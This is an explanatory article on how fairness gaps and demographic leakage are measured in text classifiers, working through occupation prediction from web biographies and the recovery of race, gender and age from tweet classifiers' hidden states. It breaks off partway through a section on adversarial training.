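# Leakage and Gap Metrics for Demographic Information in Text Classifiers

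## What a fairness metric for a text classifier measures

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Online platforms use classifiers to flag abusive posts, and employers use them to screen job applications. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and it applies the patterns in those examples to new texts.

A text classifier can work worse for some groups of people than for others. For instance, it may flag harmless posts more often when their authors write in African American English. It can also carry information about an author's gender, race or age that it was not trained to predict. Researchers call such characteristics protected attributes, meaning that a decision should not depend on them. Gap metrics compare a classifier's error rates, or the rates at which it gives a certain answer, between groups. Leakage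 metrics measure how well a separately trained program can recover a protected attribute from the classifier's internal numbers or its outputs.

Leaving the attribute out of the input does not solve the problem. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", because other features usually also encode the attribute. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) gives the example of browsing histories. Visiting pinterest.com was only slightly correlated with being female in the United States, far too weakly to reveal any one person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such cues, which together allow a good guess. Text also contains many weak cues, in spelling, slang and choice of topic.

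### From text to label

A classifier might have to decide whether the author of the tweet "I'm so tired" is happy or sad. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes such a classifier as two parts. An encoder turns the tweet's words into a vector, 300 numbers long in the paper, called the hidden state or representation. A smaller network then computes the answer from the hidden state alone.

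That smaller network is often a single linear layer, as in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021). The layer computes Wh + b, where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights and b contains a constant for each class. This gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Suppose the tweet gets 1.2 for "sad" and −0.3 for "happy". Exponentiating both scores and dividing each result by their sum turns them into probabilities, here about 82% for "sad" and 18% for "happy". The predicted label is the class with the highest score, here "sad".

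Demographic information can appear at four places along this path. One is the true labels, which exist before anyone trains a classifier. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a collection of CVs, half from people suited to management and half from people who are not. Women are rare in the managerial half because of existing social biases. If men make up 80% of that half and women 80% of the other, someone who knows only a person's label can guess their gender correctly 80% of the time. A perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce this pattern. For this reason, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), a study of gender in image recognition, reports leakage from the true labels alongside leakage from the model's predictions.

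The other three places are the hidden state, the logits and the predicted label. The logits depend only on the hidden state, and the predicted label only on the logits, so each step can lose information about the attribute but cannot add any. The step from logits to label can lose all of it. For example, a classifier might give half the women a probability of 0.9 for the positive class and the other half 0.1, and give half the men 0.6 and the other half 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5, half of each group gets the positive label, so the label reveals nothing about gender even though the probability always identifies it.

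The notation in papers does not always reflect this difference. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses ŷ for the predicted label when defining gaps and for the logits when defining leakage. A phrase like "leakage from the output" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which output it means.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Comparing accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label, between groups can hide large differences in how a classifier treats them. Suppose a classifier selects applicants for interview from two groups of 100, each with 50 qualified applicants.

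| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants rejected | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| True negative rate | 70% | 90% |
| Share of the group selected | 60% | 40% |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier selects, and the true negative rate is the share of unqualified people whom it rejects. Each rate differs between the groups by 20 points, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel out in the accuracy. A qualified applicant from group B is three times as likely to be rejected as one from group A (30% against 10%).

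Accuracy does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, as the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out, and this is a problem unless both are equally harmful. The survey gives the example of predicting child maltreatment, where missing a child at risk does more harm than a false alarm.

Real data can show a pattern close to the one in the invented table. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. On the larger collection, accuracy was 81.4% for tweets in African American English and 82.7% for tweets in white-aligned English. But among tweets that annotators had not labelled "abusive", the classifier marked 26.0% of those in African American English as abusive, against 4.5%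 of those in white-aligned English. It made the opposite mistake more often on white-aligned tweets, marking as unproblematic 30.5% of those that annotators had put in some problem category, against 4.2% for African American English.

On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, but it also wrongly labelled harmless tweets "offensive" about five times as often, at 46.3% against 9.0%. Comparing only accuracy would miss this disparity and suggest that the classifier favoured African American English.

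These rates are also measured against the crowdworkers' labels, whose accuracy is doubtful here. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to rate tweets in African American English as offensive to anyone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports later work in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If annotators mislabel harmless tweets and the classifier reproduces their mistakes, its predictions count as correct, and a gap in error rates will understate the harm.

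### Three criteria

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted label and A for the group, with 1 as the positive label and 0 and 1 as the two groups. Demographic parity requires that both groups get the positive label equally often, whatever the truth:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take the true label into account. Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is positive. In their lending example, people who would pay back a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to:

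P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people whose true label is negative, so that false positive rates must match as well as true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A gap metric measures how far a classifier is from satisfying one of these equations, usually by subtracting one side from the other. The interview classifier above has a demographic parity gap and a true positive rate gap of 20 points each. With more than two classes, there are more rates to compare, so the *fairness_metrics* module in AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, measures the distance between a group's whole distribution of predicted labels and the distribution for everyone.

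Demographic parity can be checked without knowing the true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. But Hardt and colleagues thought it seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy it by lending to creditworthy people in one group and random people in the other, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect prediction of who will repay would violate the criterion.

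That last objection is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive. The share of the group that gets the positive label is then

p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

If equalised odds holds, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The shares of the two groups that the classifier labels positive then differ by the difference in base rates times (true positive rate − false positive rate). The shares are equal only if the base rates are equal or the classifier gives positive labels at the same rate whether or not the true label is positive.

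Bargh and colleagues describe an imaginary bank where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay their mortgages on time. In one of their settings, the bank's classifier selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group. This satisfies both criteria but is no better than selecting applicants at random. A useful classifier, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, would select 40% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones.

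Equal base rates remove the conflict, but they do not make the criteria equivalent. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in one group, and rates of 60% and 40% in the other. Both groups get positive labels half the time, so demographic parity holds, but the true positive rates differ by 30 points. Elazar and Goldberg state in an appendix that parity implies equalised odds in balanced data. Their proof shows only that the two rates have the same sum in both groups, which is also true in this example, where equalised odds fails.

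*Machine learning fairness notions* makes a similar mistake in its proposition that equalised odds always gives equal accuracy. If a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70% in both groups, it satisfies equalised odds, but its accuracy is 80% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 72% in a group with a base rate of 10%.

### Attackers, chance and balance

All three criteria use the predicted label. They don't measure what the hidden state contains, and a person can't identify someone's race by looking at its 300 numbers. Researchers therefore train a separate classifier, called an attacker, to predict the protected attribute from the hidden state, leaving the original classifier unchanged. An attacker can also take logits, predicted labels or true labels as input. Its accuracy on new examples is the leakage.

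The attacker's accuracy is meaningful only relative to the chance level, the score achievable without information about the individual. The chance level is 50% for two groups of equal size. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of language models that answer library patrons' questions, uses 50% for sex and 16.7% for six categories of race and ethnicity. The chance level is higher when the groups are unequal. If women wrote 80% of the texts in a dataset, an attacker that always predicts "woman" is right 80% of the time without detecting any demographic information. Researchers avoid this problem by balancing the data so that each group has the same number of examples.

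They often need a second kind of balance, between the attribute and the task. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, men wrote 80% of the positive training tweets and women 80% of the negative ones. A sentiment classifier's hidden state should contain sentiment, so an attacker tested on data with the same skew could get gender right 80% of the time by inferring it from sentiment alone. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, where sentiment doesn't predict gender and any success has to come from something else in the hidden state.

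Accuracy well above chance proves that the demographic information is there and that an attacker can extract it. Accuracy at chance is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that this attacker was too simple or had too few examples.

### Could it influence a decision, or could someone find it out?

Leakage matters for two reasons, which sometimes call for different tests. The first is fairness. Under what Elazar and Goldberg call "fairness by blindness," a decision computed from the hidden state cannot depend on race if the hidden state contains nothing about race. But a hidden state can contain information that the decision doesn't use. If the hidden state consists of two numbers, one for sentiment and one for dialect, and the final layer gives the dialect number a weight of zero, an attacker could recover the dialect perfectly even though it has no effect on any prediction. So leakage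 shows only that decisions could depend on the attribute.

Blindness also doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates. In the earlier example, these rates are 90% and 60%, and the classifier assigns each label equally often to both groups. If the hidden state contained only the predicted label and the groups were the same size, even the best attacker would score 50%, but the 30-point gap would remain.

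The other reason is privacy. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) compares the two problems. In its fairness problem, the task is known, and the aim is to keep the sensitive attribute from influencing it. In its privacy problem, someone gives the representation to third parties, who may do anything with it, so it doesn't matter whether the original classifier used the attribute. The second kind of balance also becomes debatable, since a real attacker would exploit a correlation between sentiment and gender.

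*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the vectors a language model computes while summarising hospital stays reveal the patient's recorded race. The study used five groups of equal size, so chance was 20%. After training designed to hide race in the vector for the last token (word or word fragment) of the input, a simple attacker scored 20.3% on that vector, which is indistinguishable from chance. Attackers still reached up to about 32% on the average of the vectors for all tokens, so a hospital that stores the average can't rely on a test of the last-token vector. An attacker trained on summaries written by humans reached 29.8%, so some of the information lies in how people write about patients and would be there without any model.

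The same experiment can show good results for fairness and poor results for privacy. Han and colleagues trained tweet classifiers to resist attackers, which narrowed the gaps in error rates between dialect groups and improved accuracy. Attackers trained afterwards still recovered the dialect far more often than chance, and Han and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tried offered "meaningful privacy".

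## True positive rate gaps in predicting occupations from biographies

Recruiters who search the web for candidates often have to infer a person's occupation from their website. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested whether a text classifier doing this task correctly identifies men's and women's occupations equally often. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same for men and women in each of the 28 occupations. In 2026, researchers were still using the study's dataset and its method of measuring gaps.

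### The biographies and the classifiers

The texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 occupations that were most frequent in a small sample, merged variants (for example, "economics professor" became "professor") and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 tokens. Professors account for 118,400 of them and rappers, the smallest class, for 1,406.

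Each biography's opening sentence names the occupation, so it supplies the true label, and the classifier receives only the rest of the text. For an invented nurse called Nancy Lee, the input starts with her degree and then covers her experience with weight-loss surgery and diabetes. A quarter of the biographies in each occupation served as test data.

Most biographies of this kind are in the third person, written by their subjects or by people who know them, so De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns instead of asking the subjects. They think the inferred gender usually matches how the subjects identify, but acknowledge that a binary label leaves some people out.

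De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of turning a biography into numbers. The first, a bag of words, has one position for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the biography contains the word and a 0 if not. The second averages ready-made vectors for the words in the biography. The third is a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order and learns an "attention" weight for each, so that some words count more than others. They trained each classifier once on the full text and once on "scrubbed" text, from which they had deleted the subject's first name and words such as "he", "her" and "mr".

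### A signed gap for each occupation

With G for gender, the gap for occupation y is the true positive rate (TPR) for women minus the TPR for men:

Gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = female, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | G = male, Y = y)

A negative gap means the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than it misses men. With the bag of words and unscrubbed text, it correctly labelled 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points.

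The gaps follow the existing division of labour. De-Arteaga and colleagues correlated each occupation's gap with its share of women:

| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A gender's true positive rate tends to fall furthest below the other's in occupations where that gender is rare. The correlation between the gap and the gender's share of the occupation doesn't measure how large the gaps are, since it would stay the same if every gap shrank to a tenth of its size.

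This pattern makes an existing imbalance worse. If π is the share of women in an occupation, their share among the people whom the classifier correctly finds is

π × TPR(women) / [π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men)]

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 surgeons, 146 would be women and 854 men. The classifier would correctly identify about 80 of the women and 606 of the men, so women's share would fall to 11.6%. The ratio of women to men is multiplied by the ratio of their TPRs, 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77. Any negative gap lowers women's share, but De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "compounding" only when the group with the lower TPR is already the minority. They relate this to a principle in political philosophy that people should not add to earlier injustices. On that view, the harm depends partly on why the occupation is unbalanced.

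If the people found in one round become the candidates for the next, the factor applies again. At a constant 0.77, women's share of surgeons would drop from 14.6% to 4.4% in five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with the recurrent network, letting the gap widen as the share of women fell, and the imbalances kept growing. Both calculations assume that nobody new joins the pool, and both leave out false positives. A recruiter contacts everyone the classifier labels a surgeon, including other physicians labelled by mistake, whom the TPR does not count.

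### Without names and pronouns

To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Among the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, 14.7% had previously been labelled as models.

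Scrubbing these words reduced the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) measured the effect with a one-layer network on the same dataset. The largest gender gap fell from 51.1 to 38.5 points, which is still very large, while the TPR averaged over occupations fell only from 78.8% to 78.5%.

The scrubbed text still contains clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from it, which amounts to running an attacker on the input text instead of a hidden state. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so chance accuracy was 50% and knowing the occupation did not help predict gender. The gender classifier's accuracy was 65.5% with the bag of words and 68.2% with the recurrent network. The clues must lie in how men and women in the same occupation describe themselves,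 or in what they specialise in. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

After scrubbing, the occupation network gave the word "women" larger attention weights in every occupation, even those with almost no TPR gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap. The evidence is indirect, since an attention weight measures how much a word contributes to the hidden state, not which occupation the word makes more likely.

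### One score for 28 gaps

Anyone comparing several classifiers needs something shorter than 28 gaps for each. A plain average won't do, because a gap of +20 points in one occupation and −20 in another would average to zero. Romanov and colleagues therefore square each gap, average the squares and take the square root, which brings the result back to the original units:

RMS gap = √[ (1/28) × Σ Gap(y)² ]

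Romanov and colleagues chose this root-mean-square (RMS) gap over an average because it gives large gaps more weight. For example, if one occupation has a gap of 10 points and three have none, the average gap is 2.5 points but the RMS gap is 5, the same as if all four had gaps of 5. In their experiment, scrubbing lowered the RMS gender gap from 17.3 to 11.1 points. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced a method for erasing gender from text vectors, used the same score.

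Squaring discards the direction of each gap. A classifier that always favours the majority gender in each occupation, which compounds existing imbalances, therefore gets the same score as one that always favours the minority gender, which reduces them, if their gaps are equally large. The RMS gap can also move in the opposite direction to the overall gap. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that, for the language model Llama-3.1 on a reduced version of the dataset, a debiasing method called DDP lowered the overall TPR gap between men and women from 6.05 to 5.72 points but raised the RMS gap from 28.50 to 30.41.

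The RMS gap also ignores the size of each class. The dataset has 84 times as many professors as rappers, yet each occupation has a weight of 1/28. If the only gap were one of 20 points, the RMS gap would be 3.8 points whether it affected professors or rappers. Weighting by the number of people would give 10.9 points for professors and 1.2 for rappers. Equal weights keep small occupations from having too little effect on the score, which is a reasonable aim, but readers can't tell from the score how many people the gaps affect.

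The TPR gap does not account for false positives. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained one classifier on the biographies and measured its gender gaps with several metrics, including precision, the share of people labelled with an occupation who really have it. On the original test data, the gaps all correlated positively with the share of women in an occupation, at 0.78 for TPR, 0.61 for false positive rates and 0.71 for precision. Orgad and Belinkov then removed test biographies until every occupation had as many men as women. The first two correlations hardly changed, at 0.75 and 0.57, but the one for precision fell to −0.89.

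An invented example shows how the same classifier can produce both results.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses labelled as nurses | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 |
| Others labelled as nurses | 200 of 10,000 | 40 of 10,000 |
| Precision | 80% | 67% |
| Precision after keeping only 100 nurses of each gender | 31% | 67% |

The classifier labels too many women as nurses, but this is hard to see in the original data because it includes so many real female nurses. After balancing, 90 women are correctly labelled as nurses and 200 are wrongly labelled. The TPR gap is 10 points both before and after balancing. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test data for judging a model. However, a recruiter works with the unbalanced pool, so the first precision figure is the relevant one there.

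*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses a gap that also depends on false positives. The study prompted 16 open language models with 30,000 of the biographies and compared the distribution of predicted occupations for men with that for women. This is a demographic parity gap for many classes. Even a perfect classifier would have one, because men and women hold different jobs. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3%, less than half the 28.3% of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its accuracy was only 28.7%, compared with 47.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Answering "professor" for every biography would have been right 30.0% of the time, with no gap.

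### Gaps that close because results get worse

A TPR gap can close because the classifier gets better for the worse-served group or because it gets worse for the other, and the RMS gap is the same either way. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, applied four debiasing methods to the biographies and looked at each group's rates separately. The first method adjusts the classifier towards equal true positive rates. The second trains a separate classifier for each gender ("decoupled"), the third adds copies of the training texts with the gendered words swapped, and the fourth erases gender from the text vectors with the method of *Null It Out*.

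| | Original | Equal opportunity | Decoupled | Swapped copies | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.89 | 72.81 | 79.87 | 79.79 | 78.14 |
| RMS gap (points) | 15.65 | 11.98 | 15.61 | 14.15 | 12.11 |
| TPR, women (%) | 80.58 | 73.35 | 80.57 | 80.56 | 78.90 |
| TPR, men (%) | 78.70 | 71.41 | 78.67 | 78.51 | 76.77 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that debiasing reduced the gap but harmed both groups. This fits the equal opportunity method, under which each group lost about 7 points, and erasure, under which each lost almost 2. The losses from the other two methods are at most 0.19 points, too small to count as harm, and decoupling hardly changed the gap either.

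For surgeons, the equal opportunity method cut the gap from 26.24 to 3.25 points, mostly by lowering the TPR for men. Their TPR fell from 62.36% to 40.18%, while the TPR for women rose only from 36.12% to 36.93%. Out of 1,000 surgeons with the share of women that De-Arteaga and colleagues found, the classifier would have found 53 women and 533 men before the change, and 54 women and 343 men after it. Women's share of the surgeons found would rise from 9.0% to 13.6%, so the classifier would barely compound the existing imbalance. But a hospital that used it to advertise a post would reach one more woman and 190 fewer men. Someone worried about women's share of the profession might accept this, but it does almost nothing to help more female surgeons see the advertisement.

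For nurses, the same method closed a 10-point gap by lowering women's TPR to the men's level. It did raise the TPR for female DJs, from 46.25% to 57.50%. For psychologists, it widened the gap from 3 points to 25. Three of the four methods widened the gap in 39% of occupations, and erasure did so in 14%, even though the RMS gap fell.

Zhu and colleagues propose that, in each occupation, a method should shrink the gap without lowering the true positive rate of the group that was worse off before. None of the four methods met both conditions in more than half of the occupations. This standard is strict, since a drop of a tenth of a point counts as a failure, but reporting both groups' rates next to the gap would be enough to reveal the surgeon result.

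A gap can also shrink because the model is getting worse overall. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies from the dataset, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, the model had to choose between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. When each new biography continued the opening words of a real one, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while accuracy fell only from 80.05% to 77.38%. The model increasingly favoured women among nurses and men among professors, another example of the compounding pattern.

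In a second version, the model wrote biographies from scratch after reading three examples. The gap score rose to 18.82 in the second round and fell to 13.45 by the fifth. Meanwhile, accuracy dropped to 71.66%, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, dropped from 42.14% to 24.63%, which is about the same as guessing. A model that guesses has the same TPR for every group. Proskurina and colleagues define their gap score as the average of the squared gaps, with no square root, so its values can't be compared directly with the RMS gaps in other studies.

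### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of men and 80% of women in some occupation, and the test data contain 50 of each. Each measured rate has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. Because the two groups are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the rates has a variance of 0.0064 and a standard error of √0.0064 = 0.08, or 8 points. The difference averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 0.8 times the standard error, or 6.4 points. In about one test out of twenty, the measured gap would exceed 15 points even though the true gap is zero.

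The problem remains when occupations are combined. With 28 such occupations, the positive and negative errors would cancel out in a plain average, but squaring makes them all positive, so the RMS gap would be around 8 points even for a classifier with no true gaps. Adding occupations makes this false value less variable but no smaller. Only adding people reduces it, and a standard error of 1 point takes 3,200 people of each gender. The test data of *Bias in Bios* contain about 350 rappers. If 35 were women, the standard error of the gap for rappers would be about 7 points, yet the RMS gap gives that noisy figure the same weight as the gap for some 30,000 professors.

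Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects all the common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest difference and the average deviation. For the variance of a rate across groups, they derived its exact size:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

To correct for this, Lum and colleagues estimate the sampling variance of each group's rate and subtract the average from the measured variance between groups. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the same correction applies to each term of the RMS gap. If the measured RMS gap is 12 points and chance alone would produce 8, the corrected value is √(144 − 64), or about 8.9 points. When the subtraction gives a negative number, they set it to zero.

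The bootstrap is a common way to put an error margin around the corrected value. It draws new samples from the test data many times, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. But the test data already contain chance variation, and resampling adds more. In the example with 50 people per group, this raises the sampling variance of each rate from 0.0032 to about 0.0063. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both sources of variation.

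They tested it on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all groups had the same true rate, 95% bootstrap intervals from the uncorrected and single-corrected variances never contained the true value, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed and the groups were equally large, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 15.4% of the time, the single-corrected intervals 67.6%, and the double-corrected intervals 94.9%.

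The correction can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between age groups and between racial groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. That doesn't prove the rates are equal. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, which is too few people to determine whether its TPR differs.

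Repeating the training does not show how much a TPR depends on which people are in the test data. Zhu and colleagues trained each classifier five times, and the TPR for female surgeons varied by only 0.4 points. But they tested all five versions on the same biographies, so this variation came only from the training.

### Differences and ratios

The gaps so far are differences between true positive rates, but a classifier compounds an imbalance by the ratio of those rates. A 20-point gap multiplies the number of women per man by 0.78 if the rates are 70% for women and 90% for men, but by 0.33 if they are 10% and 30%. In Zhu and colleagues' original classifier, interior designers and paralegals had fairly similar gaps, at 24 and 29 points, but female interior designers were 1.6 times as likely as male ones to get the right label, and female paralegals were 5.5 times as likely.

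Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, asked five groups of authors why they had used a difference or a ratio in training. All five had used differences because earlier papers had. Yeh and colleagues describe a tool for predicting reoffending that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as high-risk. The difference of one percentage point looks harmless, but Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled.

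The two measures have a simple relationship. Define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger one. Then

ratio gap = difference / larger rate

No rate exceeds 1, so the ratio gap is at least as large as the difference, and a limit on the ratio gap also limits the difference. But when both rates are close to zero, a small difference can occur with a ratio gap of almost any size. Yeh and colleagues confirmed this with 1.5 million randomly generated classifiers for each setting they tested, on data that included political statements labelled as true or false. The two measures rose and fell together for accuracy, which stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, but for false positive and false negative rates, the same difference occurred with widely varying ratios. They recommend using ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, and reporting both where possible.

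Whether a gap is measured as a difference or a ratio matters a great deal for false positives in occupation prediction. With 28 classes, almost everyone is outside any given occupation, so false positive rates are tiny. In the invented nurse example, they are 2% for women and 0.4% for men, a difference of 1.6 points but a ratio of five to one.

Ratios have their own drawback, because they depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The bag-of-words classifier correctly identified female surgeons 0.77 times as often as male ones. It missed 45.5% of the women and 29% of the men, a ratio of 1.57. The difference is 16.5 percentage points either way. The first ratio is relevant to the make-up of a shortlist, and the second to a female surgeon's risk of being overlooked.

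## Recovering race, gender and age from the hidden states of tweet classifiers

Deleting names and pronouns from a biography leaves enough clues for a classifier to guess the subject's gender. An occupation classifier might not keep those clues in its hidden state, since it could discard whatever it does not need for the task. To test whether classifiers retain demographic information, Elazar and Goldberg trained them on tweets, using tasks with no obvious link to demographics, then tried to predict the writers' race, gender and age from the hidden states.

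### The tweets and the two tasks

Elazar and Goldberg were interested in credit, insurance and hiring decisions, but found no public dataset that combined such decisions with texts and protected attributes. They instead chose two tasks whose true labels come from the tweets themselves. For the sentiment task, they labeled each tweet positive or negative based on its emojis, then removed the emojis. For the mention task, they deleted user names from the tweets and trained the classifier to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

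The race labels come from DIAL, a collection of 59.2 million tweets whose creators inferred the labels from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg trained on 166,000 of these tweets and tested on 10,000. For gender and age they used PAN16, which has up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 Twitter users. Its annotators looked up the users' LinkedIn profiles and judged gender from names and photographs, and age from birth dates or the start of a degree. The two age groups are 18 to 34 and 35 or over.

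In the basic version of each dataset, half the tweets in each task class come from each group, so the chance level is 50%.

### Measuring leakage from the hidden state

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the task classifier, an encoder followed by a small task network. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the tweet word by word.
2. Freeze the encoder.
3. Run all the tweets through it and store their hidden states.
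4. Train an attacker to predict the protected attribute from the stored hidden states. It has the same design as the small task network and no access to the tweets or the encoder.
5. Measure the attacker's accuracy on the hidden states of held-out tweets.

The encoder must stay frozen while the attacker trains. Otherwise the encoder would learn to detect race, and a high score would not be evidence about the original classifier.

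The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the accuracy of a network that Elazar and Goldberg trained from scratch to predict the attribute.

| Task and attribute | Trained directly | Leakage, balanced training | Leakage, unbalanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
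| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

In balanced data, race does not help predict sentiment, but it can still be predicted from the sentiment classifier's hidden state with 64.5% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg did not find this surprising, since developers routinely reuse representations trained for one task in another, which works only because the representations contain more information than the first task requires.

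In the unbalanced version, each group wrote most of the tweets in one of the two task classes, so detecting the attribute helps the classifier predict the class. If one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other wrote 80% of the negative ones, a classifier that predicted race with 83.9% accuracy and then chose that group's usual sentiment would be right about 70% of the time. The sentiment classifier achieved only 67.4% on balanced data. Unbalanced training raised the sentiment classifier's accuracy to 79.5% and the leakage of race to 73.5%. The imbalance barely changed the leakage of age.

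The attacker's data stayed balanced throughout, so that the attacker could not infer race from sentiment. If a hidden state contained only a guess at the sentiment, correct 79.5% of the time for both groups, an attacker could predict race with 0.795 × 0.8 + 0.205 × 0.2 = 67.7% accuracy on tweets with the 80/20 skew, but only 50% on balanced tweets.

Skewed data can lead an attacker to use task information even when it could predict the attribute perfectly without it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this may happen with a linear attacker, for hidden states in which some numbers identify the attribute perfectly and others encode only the task. Standard training favours the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. If sentiment happens to match the group among those examples, using sentiment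 as well increases the distance.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, a publicly released encoder that other developers were already using. *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (2017) introduced the network, which learned about emotion by predicting which of 64 emojis belonged to each of 1.2 billion tweets. According to *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022), it has a layer of word vectors, two recurrent layers that read in both directions, an attention layer and a final prediction layer. Attackers predicted race from its hidden states with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%.

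For race and age, these scores are higher than those of the networks trained directly. The direct scores measure only what a small network could learn from about 160,000 tweets, although Elazar and Goldberg call them an upper bound on leakage. Part of DeepMoji's leakage may come from differences in how groups use emojis, since its training data was not balanced. In a 2018 talk, Elazar and Goldberg cited such correlations as a reason for running the balanced experiments.

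### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to remove the attribute while the classifier is still learning. A second network, the adversary, receives the hidden state and learns to predict the attribute. Meanwhile, the encoder learns to make the adversary fail without losing what the task requires. Let h(x) be the hidden state of tweet x, c the task network, y the true label and z the protected attribute. L is a loss, which is larger the less probability a network gives to the correct answer. The two sides then minimise different quantities:

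adversary: L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and task network: L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

The number λ sets how much the encoder cares about defeating the adversary relative to doing the task.
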